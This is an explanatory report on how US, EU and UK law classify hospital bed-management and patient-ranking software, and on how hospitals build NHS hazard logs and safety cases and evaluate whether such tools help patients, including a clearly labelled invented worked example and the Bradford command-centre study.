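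The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies EHR software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments, and 99% of them reported having it in 2024. ONC's 2023 rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified software to let users see information about the software's predictive tools. This information, often called a model card, includes each tool's value, proper use and known risks, and how the developer maintains it, according to Healthcare Dive.

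HTI-1 did not set a minimum accuracy, and it did not cover bed-management products outside a certified record system. But it defined predictive tools broadly, based on whether a model had learned from training data rather than on risk, so it could cover a bed forecast inside an EHR even where FDA would not regulate the forecast.

ONC's new HTI-5 rule removes these disclosure duties, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) gives 28 December 2026 as the date the removal takes effect. The old requirements remain in the regulations until then. A hospital that relies on a model card should save a copy now, because the vendor may stop updating it or take it down.

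According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC proposed the change because nobody had shown that model cards were useful in clinical practice and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The first reason deserves some weight, since a bed manager on a night shift is not going to read a description of training data. But the people who choose and test the software can use that information. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the model card requirements as some of the only federal transparency safeguards for healthcare AI.

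In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that developers will have more time for what hospitals need. According to Legal 500, however, ONC assumes in its own analysis that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than directly cut prices. Hospitals that commented on the proposal expected to have to check products themselves and negotiate for information they used to get by right. A large hospital group can probably do this, but a 25-bed rural hospital has little bargaining power.

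The contract for a bed or transfer tool should require the vendor to disclose which hospitals and years the training data came from, every input, the calibration results, and the results for different groups of patients. It should also require notice before each update. The rules may change further. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the health department could propose the next rule in the series before the end of the year.

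### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

In the EU, the intensive-care score must comply with two laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, including the prediction and prognosis of disease. The AI Act covers AI in many fields, but most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

MDCG 2019-11, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, sets out criteria for deciding whether software is a medical device. The criteria are whether the software does more than store, send or search for data, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether its purpose is medical. The guidance lists hospital information systems for patient admission, appointments and billing as examples of software that is not a device, though a module added to such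 a system may be one.

The bed forecast does more than store data, but it produces totals for managers. The London forecast calculates each patient's chance of admission as an intermediate step, but its purpose stays the same as long as staff see only the total. If the vendor adds a screen that lists each patient's probability and suggests how doctors should use it, the classification needs to be reviewed.

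A ranked bed list concerns an individual patient, but matching her recorded needs to a room is close to the guidance's admissions example. The list becomes a medical device if it predicts her clinical outcome. The intensive-care score already makes that kind of prediction.

EU law then sorts devices by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Under the guidance, the class also depends on how strongly the software steers the decision, and software for triage in a critical situation is class IIb. The score is therefore probably class IIb, and a vendor that puts it in class I should have to explain why. An independent body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold. In December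 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the classification rule, so a buyer should ask which version a vendor applied.

An annex to the AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use, but the Act does not define the phrase. A tool that ranks emergency department patients for intensive-care beds fits its ordinary meaning. The word "emergency" fits less well if the tool ranks only patients recovering from planned surgery. The tool would still be high-risk in that case, because the Act also classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a device that needs an independent assessment.

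The forecast is not triage because it doesn't choose between patients. The bed list usually isn't either, because it is used to decide where one patient should go, not who should go first. It becomes triage when the hospital is nearly full. If the software offers the last side room to one of four waiting patients, it has ranked that patient above the other three, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

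The annex also covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential services, including healthcare. If an EU region ran a bed-regulation system like the one in Minas Gerais, lawyers might argue that this entry applied too. But a score that came only from a points table written by people would probably not count as AI under the Act, though it could still be a medical device. A hospital therefore needs to know how a score works to determine which law governs it.

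An exception covers listed systems that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. It does not apply to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of their health. A vendor therefore could not use the exception for the intensive-care score by pointing out that a doctor makes the final decision.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires many of the safeguards that the evidence on overrides supports. Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also help users stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the treating doctor cannot change a score and the regulating doctor never answers the phone, arguably no one has that authority.

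Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the tool's purpose. Developers must also check the data for biases and for gaps, such as the missing albumin results in SafeNET's training data. The hospital must make sure that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, so if it knows that its oxygen readings arrive four hours late, it cannot leave that problem entirely to the vendor.

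The hospital must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell patients when it uses a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the effects of such a system on fundamental rights before they use it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An intensive-care score that is high-risk on both grounds should meet the duties by the earlier date. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so the postponement gives vendors no extra time to get a device assessed.

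A hospital can also take on a developer's duties without meaning to. Under the AI Act, it becomes the provider if it builds its own score, or if it buys a product that is not high-risk and puts it to a high-risk use. For example, a hospital might buy a tool that predicts length of stay for planning discharges, and a manager might start using the predictions to choose which emergency patient gets the next intensive-care bed. The hospital would be responsible for that use because the vendor never sold the tool for it. Medical device law has an exemption for products that a hospital makes and uses itself, subject to conditions such as having a quality-management system and explaining why no product on the market meets its needs.

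### The device line in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether software is a medical device. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Under MHRA guidance, software that only does administrative work, such as booking appointments, is unlikely to be a device. Decision support usually is a device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data to help a clinician decide about care. The forecast and a simple bed list are therefore not medical devices, but the intensive-care score probably is.

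MHRA recently made the same distinction for software that listens to clinical conversations. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that MHRA does not regulate such products as devices if their only purpose is to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A tool that summarises transfer calls would presumably also be outside device law, even if it made mistakes like those in the Vanderbilt test. MHRA advises users of these products to consider what information and practices they need to use them safely.

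Even software that counts as a medical device may get little outside scrutiny. Much of it is in class I, the lowest risk class, and manufacturers classify and register it themselves. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the government, found that this limits understanding of the risks to patients, and that some products may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

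The commission's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, recommends updating the definition of a medical device and improving the system of risk classes. According to *Safe, Fast and Trusted* by techUK, a trade association for technology companies, the commission also wants more clarity about when administrative tools and some low-risk decision support are not devices. It proposes regulating a product's functions separately, so that a command centre's bed map could stay unregulated while its deterioration score went through review. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes a further recommendation that developers be able to get early written advice on classification from MHRA, which would give hospitals something firmer to rely on than the vendor's opinion.

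The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This did not change the law. MHRA will consult by spring 2027 on which software counts as a device. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) says the government will then use secondary legislation to change the definitions and classes.

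Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists changes MHRA is considering, including exemptions for certain software and a new approach to intended purpose that would take account of what a product does, how it is designed and where people use it. The exemptions could make MHRA less likely to regulate bed tools, although the new approach could make it more likely to regulate some of them. NHS clinical safety standards apply in England whether or not software is a medical device, so a tool that MHRA does not regulate still needs a safety case.

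### Tools that shape care without device review

Suppose two companies sell the same model. One says it predicts which ward patients will deteriorate, so that doctors can treat them sooner. The other says it forecasts demand for intensive-care beds and suggests an "admission sequence". Both products list the same patients in the same order, and a doctor with one free bed gives it to the first patient on the list. Regulators would recognise the first product as a medical device. The second may reach hospitals without review, because its maker can argue that it is administrative and a regulator may never check what it shows doctors.

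Even a genuinely administrative tool can affect a lot of care. If a forecast leaves a hospital three beds short each night, and three patients each board for eight extra hours, the delay totals 24 patient-hours a night, or 8,760 a year. No single patient could easily show that the forecast caused their delay. Device law is aimed mainly at tools that can harm an identifiable patient, and much less at tools that make everyone wait a little longer.

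US law lets FDA bring clinical decision support back under device law, by a formal order, if it finds that a type of software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That power does not cover administrative software. FDA could argue that a dangerous product was never administrative, but if the product is administrative, Congress would have to change the law before FDA could regulate it as a device. The Cures Act requires a report every two years on the risks and benefits of excluded software. The last one, FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions*, came out in December 2024, so the next is due this month.

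There are good reasons to leave most bed software out. Hospitals change how they work, and their forecasts have to change with them, as the London hospital's did. If each such change needed a regulator's approval, a hospital might spend months using a forecast it knew was wrong. Regulators can approve some changes in advance, but only those the maker foresees, and no maker can foresee every new ward or clinic.

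Device review would also miss many of the worst problems. An assessor could confirm that a model was accurate on test data and never learn that a particular hospital enters discharges two hours late. The lost orders at the veterans' hospital in Spokane came from how that system was set up and connected. Without a bed tool, tired staff allocate beds by whiteboard and phone, which no regulator reviews either. If regulation makes better tools too expensive, patients may be worse off.

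These arguments are convincing for forecasts and displays, but much weaker for tools that rank patients. A priority score requires a clinical judgment about who can wait, and a mistake can be fatal. The score also doesn't need to change every time a hospital opens a clinic. Having a doctor make the final decision is not a good reason to skip testing the score, because people miss many of a tool's mistakes, as the mammography experiment showed.

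Hospitals can require safety information in their contracts with vendors, but this protects only the patients of hospitals that know what to ask for. It also keeps each hospital's findings private. If five hospitals find that a tool scores patients with paralysis too low, a sixth may buy it the next month without hearing about the problem. Device law at least requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator, which can compare reports from different hospitals.

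Neither industry nor the wider public seems content with Britain's current rules. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's research disagreed that the rules are enough to ensure safety and performance standards, while techUK says two-thirds of industry respondents thought they restricted innovation. Both complaints could be right if the rules are too strict for low-risk software and too lax for software that ranks patients.

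It would make more sense to classify these tools by what they display. A tool that shows only totals or free beds could stay outside device law, while one that ranks named patients by need would go through regulatory review, however the vendor describes it. The MHRA's proposed approach to intended purpose comes closest to this, but it is not yet law. Until regulators decide, a hospital can apply this rule to its own purchases and refuse to use a patient ranking unless the vendor supplies the evidence a device regulator would ask for.

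## Writing the hazard log and the safety case

A vendor's evidence is of little use until a hospital compares it with the ways the tool could harm its own patients. Hospitals do this in two documents. The hazard log is a list, kept up to date, of the ways a system could harm patients and the controls for each. The safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

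Safety cases began in the nuclear industry, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol. A safety case usually has to show that the people responsible have understood and dealt with every relevant risk. Showing that a product follows a set of technical standards is easier, but it would not reveal a risk such as an intensive-care unit updating its bed count only at shift changes.

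### The NHS procedure

Two English standards cover the hazard log and safety case. DCB0129 applies to the makers of health software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who is a registered health professional trained in clinical risk assessment. A maker can give the same safety case to every customer, but each hospital must assess the product in its own setting. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says a health organisation considering a product can ask for the maker's safety documents and should get them.

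The first step is to write down the intended use. "Supports patient flow" is too vague to assess. A better version would be: "Transfer centre nurses use the tool to find an intensive-care unit for ventilated adults who need to move between the region's six hospitals. A doctor at each hospital approves every transfer." Assessors can then check, for example, whether the software stops a nurse from entering a child's details.

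Next, the people who do the work look for hazards. For this tool, they might include a transfer centre nurse, the nurse in charge of an intensive-care unit, an ambulance crew member and the engineer who maintains the ADT connection. They go through a transfer step by step, asking what would happen if each piece of information were missing, late, wrong or about another patient. The engineer may not know that a unit still counts a bed as open when the nurse assigned to it is helping on another ward, and the nurses may not know that messages can arrive in the wrong order.

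The log should separate causes from hazards. An outdated bed count is a cause, and the hazard is that the tool shows a staffed bed where there is none. A clerk who has just typed the wrong number can cause the same hazard, and a control that removes old data would not catch that error.

The group then rates each hazard by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The NHS's *Core Information Standard* includes a published safety case with a scoring matrix that classes the death of one patient as "major" and the deaths of several as "catastrophic". The third column below is an invented example of how a hospital could make the likelihood categories more precise.

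| Likelihood | NHS meaning, shortened | Example of a local definition | Score if one patient could die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Almost certain | At least once a month | 5 |
| High | Expected in most cases | At least once a year | 4 |
| Medium | Possible | Once in 1 to 10 years | 3 |
| Low | Usually will not happen | Once in 10 to 100 years | 3 |
| Very low | Negligible | Less than once in 100 years | 2 |

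Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A 3 is undesirable, and the hospital may accept it only when reducing the risk further is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a 1 needs no action.

Without local definitions, the NHS wording can make a dangerous tool look reasonable. If a tool caused one death in every 100 transfers, the other 99 patients would survive, so an assessor could call the likelihood "low" and give it a 3. At 200 transfers a year, the tool would cause two deaths a year.

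After rating a hazard, the group adds controls and rates it again. Automatic controls are generally better than procedures, which are better than reminders and training, because people forget. The clinical safety officer then decides whether to approve the safety case, and managers decide whether to go live.

The log stays open after that, because a software update, a seventh hospital joining the network, a new shift pattern or a near miss could change a hazard's rating. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires the log to show the history of each hazard, from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. A hospital can then check whether anyone has looked at an entry since the tool changed.

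### A revision in progress and poor compliance

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported the start of a review in December 2024. NHS England then held 11 focus groups and ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The next step is a report on the responses, with a proposed approach to the revision.

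NHS England acknowledges in *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a background document for the consultation, that the current standards do not deal adequately with AI. In the questionnaire, it asks whether lower-risk products should have fewer requirements, whether the standards should cover connections with other companies' systems, and who should be responsible for risks that pass from one system to another. The last two questions matter a great deal for bed tools because the lost orders and wrong medicine codes at the US veterans' hospitals were failures between connected systems.

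The revision may also have more legal force. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the 2018 versions, which is weaker than having to comply. Parliament later changed the underlying law to say "must comply", and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

Many hospitals do not follow the present standards, and nobody monitors compliance centrally. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The 178 that said how many digital products they used reported a total of 14,747 (counting a product once for each organisation that used it). Of the products for which organisations gave information about assurance, only 17.3% had safety documents under both standards, and 70.1% had none.

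A missing document does not prove that a product is dangerous, and the study did not assess the quality of the documents that existed. Some hospitals may also have thought that the standards did not cover a product. Oskrochi and colleagues point out that the original text covers any product that provides electronic information for health or social care, while later guidance refers to products that influence direct care in or near real time. A bed forecast for the next four hours affects how long tonight's patients wait, so a hospital should write at least a short hazard log for it, even if a vendor argues that it falls outside the later guidance. A tool that ranks patients needs a much longer log.

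### A ventilated patient and a bed with no nurse

The figures in this worked entry are invented. Staff use the transfer tool for 200 ventilated patients a year. Its bed information is on average just over two hours old, and a free intensive-care bed has about a 10% chance of being filled in any hour, so about 20% of the beds it recommends (40 a year) are already taken. Another four patients a year lose their bed after the receiving hospital has accepted them, for example because a nurse goes home sick. Of the patients who arrive to find no staffed bed, one in 20 dies as a result.

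| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool shows a staffed intensive-care bed at a hospital that has none |
| Cause | Another patient took the bed, or its nurse became unavailable, and the bed state is out of date |
| Effect | A ventilated patient waits in an ambulance or emergency department, or travels on to a third hospital, and could die |
| Existing control | A doctor at the receiving hospital must accept the patient |
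| Initial rating | Major harm, high likelihood: 4, unacceptable |
| Added controls | An age limit on bed data, a call to the receiving unit, and a hold before departure |
| Final rating | Major harm, low likelihood: 3, undesirable |
| Person responsible | The transfer centre's medical director |
| Reopen if | A patient arrives to no staffed bed, a unit changes how it counts beds, or the software changes |

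In the initial rating, the assessors give no credit for the accepting doctor's check, because nobody has measured how often that doctor notices that a bed has no nurse. With 44 wrong arrivals a year, the hospitals would expect 2.2 deaths a year. If the assessors assumed that the doctor caught 90% of the problems, they would expect one death about every four and a half years, and the initial rating would be 3.

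Safehand, a consultancy that trains people in the standards, says in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* that users of NHS England's template interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many different ways. Two hospitals could give the same tool different initial ratings for that reason alone, so whoever writes the log has to state which controls the initial rating includes.

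Each added control needs its own evidence:

| Added control | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data-age limit | The tool hides a unit if nobody has confirmed its bed count in the past 30 minutes | Testers cut off each unit's data in turn, and every unit disappeared on time. In silent running, 380 of 400 beds shown were still staffed when someone phoned |
| Call to the receiving unit | The unit's nurse in charge reserves the bed and names the nurse who will look after the patient | In practice cases with no staffed bed, the call revealed the problem 57 times out of 60 |
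| Hold before departure | The ambulance waits until the unit confirms the bed again, no more than 15 minutes before leaving | In 30 drills where the unit lost the bed after the first call, the crew stayed put 27 times |

The age limit reduces the number of beds that are already unavailable from 40 to ten a year. The call misses 5% of those ten, or 0.5 a year. The hold misses 10% of the four beds lost later each year, or 0.4 a year. That leaves 0.9 wrong arrivals a year and about one death every 22 years, which is a low likelihood under the local definitions.

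The tests were fairly small, so the controls could be worse than they look. The results are consistent with a call that catches only 86% of problems and a hold that catches only 73%. At those rates there would be a death about every eight years, which is a medium likelihood, and the score would still be 3.

The controls have cut the expected number of deaths by a factor of about 50 but lowered the score by only one point, so the log should record the estimated frequency as well as the score. Because a score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, the hospitals should also consider agreeing on a backup unit before each departure. If they decide not to, the safety officer should record why.

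Controls can create hazards too. The age limit may hide a unit that has a bed, and the hold keeps a critically ill patient waiting in a hospital that cannot treat her. Each hazard needs its own entry, with a rule for what happens if the receiving unit does not answer the phone. For example, the medical director on call could have five minutes to choose between waiting and using the backup unit.

### When human review counts as a control

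The easiest control to write in a hazard log is "a clinician reviews every recommendation". In a template assessment for another Federated Data Platform product, which suggests patients to fill free operating-theatre time, NHS England similarly states that all suggestions require review. Such wording describes what staff should do, but a safety case needs to show how often they would notice a bad suggestion.

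Under the local definitions above, most steps down the likelihood scale represent a tenfold reduction. Review therefore justifies moving down one of these steps only if reviewers catch at least 90% of the dangerous errors. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave the right rating only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If bed managers did equally well, review would roughly halve the number of errors that reach patients. That would be worthwhile, but it usually would not change the score.

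A hospital could test whether reviewers catch at least 90% of wrong recommendations by planting some in practice cases. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of catching 29 out of 29 would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%, so a perfect score on 29 cases is reasonable evidence that the rate is above 90%. Showing that it is above 99%, enough for a drop of two steps, would take a perfect score on 299 cases. Few hospitals will run that many, so most should not claim a two-step drop for human review.

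The practice cases also have to match the hazard. A bed manager who reliably notices a surgical patient on a medical ward may never notice that a bed count is two hours old, because the screen looks normal. The test should give reviewers the same amount of time they will have on a busy night. If they catch 29 of 29 with ten minutes for each case, that is weak evidence of how many they would catch with two minutes.

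*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding evidence from explainable AI to the hazard log and safety case, which could help assessors find hazards. For example, an analysis of SafeNET's inputs might show whether a missing albumin result lowers a patient's risk score. But an explanation on the reviewer's screen should not count as a control until a hospital has tested it, because in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

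### What machine learning adds

If the vendor adds a trained model that predicts whether a bed will still be staffed when the patient arrives, the safety case has to rely more on the data, the training process and tests. This is because engineers can't find and correct the rule that caused a mistake, as they can with ordinary software.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for this. The method has six stages, each with a template for the argument that the developers have to make. The bed examples in this table are not from the guidance.

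| Stage | What developers have to show | Example for the bed model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which part of the system's safety depends on the model | The model predicts whether the bed will be staffed, and the call and hold catch some of its errors |
| Safety requirements | What the model must achieve, in measurable terms | When it gives a bed a 95% chance or higher, at least 95% of those beds are staffed on arrival, at every unit, day and night |
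| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The data include winter nights and the smallest unit |
| Learning | Why they chose this model and these settings | A log explains why they preferred a decision tree to a neural network |
| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on data they have not seen | A separate team tests it on nights when two units closed beds at once |
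| Deployment | That it still meets them inside the live system | Silent running uses bed data with the usual delays |

The templates use a diagram format called Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. For the bed model, the top claim might be that it meets its safety requirements in the region's six hospitals. A smaller claim would be that the test data represent those hospitals, and the evidence would be a count of the cases from each unit, by season and time of day. The count would make gaps easy to see, such as only three cases from the smallest unit.

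The team that gathers the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep the data from the developers. Otherwise the developers could adjust the model until it handled those cases, without fixing the general problem. This is stricter than the usual practice of setting aside a random sample of the data, which may contain few difficult nights.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn that models predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are very sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity. If a unit admits only the sickest patients when it is full, a model trained on data from a quiet year will be applied to a different group of patients. The safety case should list assumptions such as unchanged admission criteria, and the hospital should check that they still hold once the tool is in use.

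The guidance requires developers to predict the model's likely errors, record them in a log, and design the rest of the system to stay safe when they occur. For the bed model, developers might predict overconfidence just after a shift change and require a new call to the unit at those times. They must also explain how they handle missing data, and the guidance gives the example of estimating missing blood pressures from patients' ages. That may be acceptable for predicting long-term heart disease, but it would be dangerous in a score for intensive-care beds, because a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing would get a typical value for someone her age.

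The method covers only the machine-learning part of the system. It assumes that someone has already identified the system's hazards correctly, so even a flawless argument about the model would not cover the hazard of a bed without a nurse if the assessors had never considered it. The method was also designed mainly for models trained on labelled past data, so it is less suited to reinforcement learning, used in one of the early bed-request methods, or to a language model that summarises transfer calls.

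In England, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds points specific to healthcare. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined how the method could apply to health products. The team came from NHS Digital, York and two manufacturers, and included Ibrahim Habli, who had helped write the method, so this was not an independent test. A controlled comparison seems unlikely to show whether hospitals that use the method harm fewer patients, because serious harm from any one tool is rare.

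The British standard BS 30440, published in 2023, is closer to an audit list. It sets out the evidence a maker of healthcare AI should have at each stage of a product's life, from the idea through development, validation and deployment to monitoring. An outside assessor can check a product against the standard, and a hospital can ask for this assessment when inviting bids. BS 30440 complements the two NHS standards. An audit of the product could show that the vendor tested the bed model properly, but the hospital would still need to find out how its own units count beds. The project on machine-learning safety by the University of York and NHS Digital also led to a report by BSI, Britain's standards body, that compares the standards available for health software.

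### The American guidance

The United States has no direct equivalent of DCB0160. The closest is voluntary guidance published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations said they would follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification programme.

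The American guidance is broader than the NHS standards but less specific about how to reason from a hazard to a control. A hospital could set up an AI committee, train its staff and monitor accuracy without asking what happens when a ventilated patient arrives and no staffed bed is available. An American hospital could use the guidance to decide who is responsible for a tool, and the NHS hazard log to record the tool's hazards and controls.

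An earlier checklist from CHAI (2024) can help with that. It is a self-review tool meant to get developers and hospital teams to discuss the whole system, including people, data, infrastructure and real workflows. A team that wants to launch soon may judge its own work too leniently, so at the least, someone with no stake in the launch date should check the answers about the riskiest hazards.

The American approach has one advantage over England's. If safety events reach a shared, confidential reporting system, hospitals can learn about hazards their own staff never thought of. An English hospital's log might contain the same information, but other hospitals will not benefit unless the hospital shares it.

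### Safety documents for the Federated Data Platform

NHS England has published detailed data protection impact assessments for OPTICA, the NHS discharge tracker, and for the platform it runs on. The law requires these privacy documents when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A clinical safety assessment instead examines whether using the software could injure a patient. An error in a bed list could send a patient to the wrong hospital even if the list is encrypted, seen only by authorised staff and deleted on time.

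NHS England's *Overarching data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the Federated Data Platform (FDP)* covers privacy risks common to the whole platform, including outages and poor data quality. Further assessments cover the shared data model and each product. Each hospital is responsible for adapting the product template to its own use.

Some of the risks in the OPTICA template are also clinical. One is that staff will enter information only in OPTICA and not in the clinical record, which NHS England rates as a medium risk even after training. If a social worker notes only in OPTICA that a patient's home oxygen has not arrived, a ward nurse who checks only the clinical record could send the patient home without it. A hazard log entry for this risk would need a severity, a likelihood and a control stronger than training.

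The template rates the remaining risk from errors and gaps in the source systems as low, with a "remote" likelihood of harm. The safeguards it lists are that OPTICA takes only part of the existing record and that the hospital will keep its records accurate through its usual processes. "Remote" seems optimistic because tests and notes often reached the record late in the studies described earlier, and a hospital should check this rating against its own data. The template leaves each hospital to explain how it corrects inaccurate data.

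On clinical safety, the template says that OPTICA has completed "a robust clinical assurance process", both as a project and within the platform's own framework. This may well be true, but readers cannot judge it without seeing the hazards, ratings and evidence.

Cambridge University Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* describes local checks in more detail. Before launch, the trust completed a safety case, which its chief clinical information officer approved, and a separate privacy assessment, which its data protection officer and the manager responsible for the data approved. Staff also assessed how OPTICA would work with Epic, the trust's EHR, and reported problems to NHS England's platform team. The trust says these were addressed before launch. It was right to do this work before launch and sensible to keep the two approvals separate.

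The trust did not formally compare OPTICA with other discharge tools, because the platform is free to hospitals and, according to the trust, national planning rules require its use. The overarching privacy assessment, however, says organisations can use the platform "if they choose". A clinical safety officer needs to know which is true, because refusing approval has little effect if the hospital has to use the product anyway.

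Cambridge University Hospitals says it will keep using OPTICA while the tool helps patients, unless regulators direct it to stop, and will review its use if national requirements or guidance change. It does not name a safety finding that would lead it to suspend the tool. A hazard log could specify one, such as two patients in a month going home without equipment that OPTICA had listed as outstanding.

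The trust's page does not include the safety case itself. It also does not mention DCB0160 or a clinical safety officer, although the chief clinical information officer may hold that role too. Readers therefore cannot tell what the problems with Epic were, how the trust rated them or how staff tested the fixes.

The NHS has published this kind of material before. The *Core Information Standard* safety case is online with its scoring matrix, and *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* summarises the safety case and hazard log for software that connects decision-support systems. A hospital might have to remove details that would help an attacker, but it could still publish the hazards, ratings and controls. The next hospital to connect OPTICA to Epic could then start with Cambridge's list of problems instead of rediscovering them.

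## Judging whether the tool helps patients: evidence from hospitals

A hospital can control every hazard in its log without the tool benefiting patients. Finding out whether patients do better requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the tool, and most published figures on bed and discharge software don't attempt this. One of the few thorough evaluations was of a command centre in Bradford, in northern England. Deaths fell there, but they also fell at neighbouring hospitals without a command centre.

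### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Claims that a tool helps are usually based on comparing the averages before and after its launch. Suppose patients who are ready to leave a hospital spend 1,000 extra days in its beds in January, and the number falls by ten every month because the council is opening more care-home places. The average for that year is 945 days a month. The hospital then installs a discharge tool that has no effect. The average for the second year is 825 days a month, so the hospital can truthfully report a 13% fall since the launch.

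Other causes can also make a tool seem to help when it doesn't. Managers often buy software after an unusually bad winter, and the next winter will probably be better with or without it. A new ward may open in the same month that the tool is introduced. Staff may also start recording delays differently because the tool has a field for them.

An interrupted time series uses all the weekly or monthly figures instead of two averages. Researchers fit a line to the figures from before the launch, extend it, and measure how far the later figures depart from it. A simple version is

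*outcome in month t = a + b × t + L × (0 before the launch, 1 after) + S × (months since the launch)*

where *a* is the starting level, *b* is the trend already under way, *L* is the jump at the launch and *S* is the change in trend afterwards. In the example, the old trend predicts 880 delay days in the first month of the second year. The hospital has 880, so the estimated effect is zero. If it had 840, the jump would be −40.

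A mild January could also cause a 40-day drop in delays. Researchers can check this with a control hospital, a similar one without the tool. If the control hospital's delays were 30 days below its own trend that month, only about ten of the 40 days could be due to the tool. The comparison is unreliable if something other than the tool affects only one of the hospitals, or if the control hospital starts copying the other. The Bradford researchers faced both problems.

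### The command centre at Bradford

Bradford Royal Infirmary has 800 beds. In its command centre, up to 30 staff sit facing eight large screens, which show how full the hospital is, which patients are waiting for a transfer or discharge, and whose condition is worsening. The screens update every three minutes. Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues (2024) write in *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* that the "AI" there, as in other command centres, may be no more than simple rules that trigger alerts. The results from Bradford are therefore evidence about displays and alerts, and have little bearing on tools that rank patients.

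Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, analysed records from 1 January 2018 to 31 August 2021 for 203,807 emergency admissions at Bradford and 291,018 at the control site, the nearby Calderdale and Huddersfield hospitals. Researchers on the same project observed the command centre for 72 hours over nine months and interviewed 15 staff at Bradford and four at Huddersfield.

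Bradford first ran a programme to change how staff managed patient flow, then brought in the command centre's screens, then opened the centre fully. Training across the hospital began at the same time, stopped during the pandemic and resumed in May 2021. The table shows deaths in hospital as a percentage of emergency admissions. The modelled changes are in percentage points from the baseline.

| Phase | Observed, Bradford | Observed, control | Modelled change, Bradford | Modelled change, control | Difference (95% interval) |
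|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, January–June 2018 | 1.5% | 3.3% | – | – | – |
| Patient flow programme, from July 2018 | 1.1% | 2.9% | −1.4 | −2.0 | 0.6 (−0.6 to 1.9) |
| Screens introduced, from May 2019 | 1.0% | 2.5% | −1.5 | −2.3 | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.2) |
| Centre activated, from December 2019 | 1.7% | 4.3% | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0.04 (−1.2 to 1.3) |
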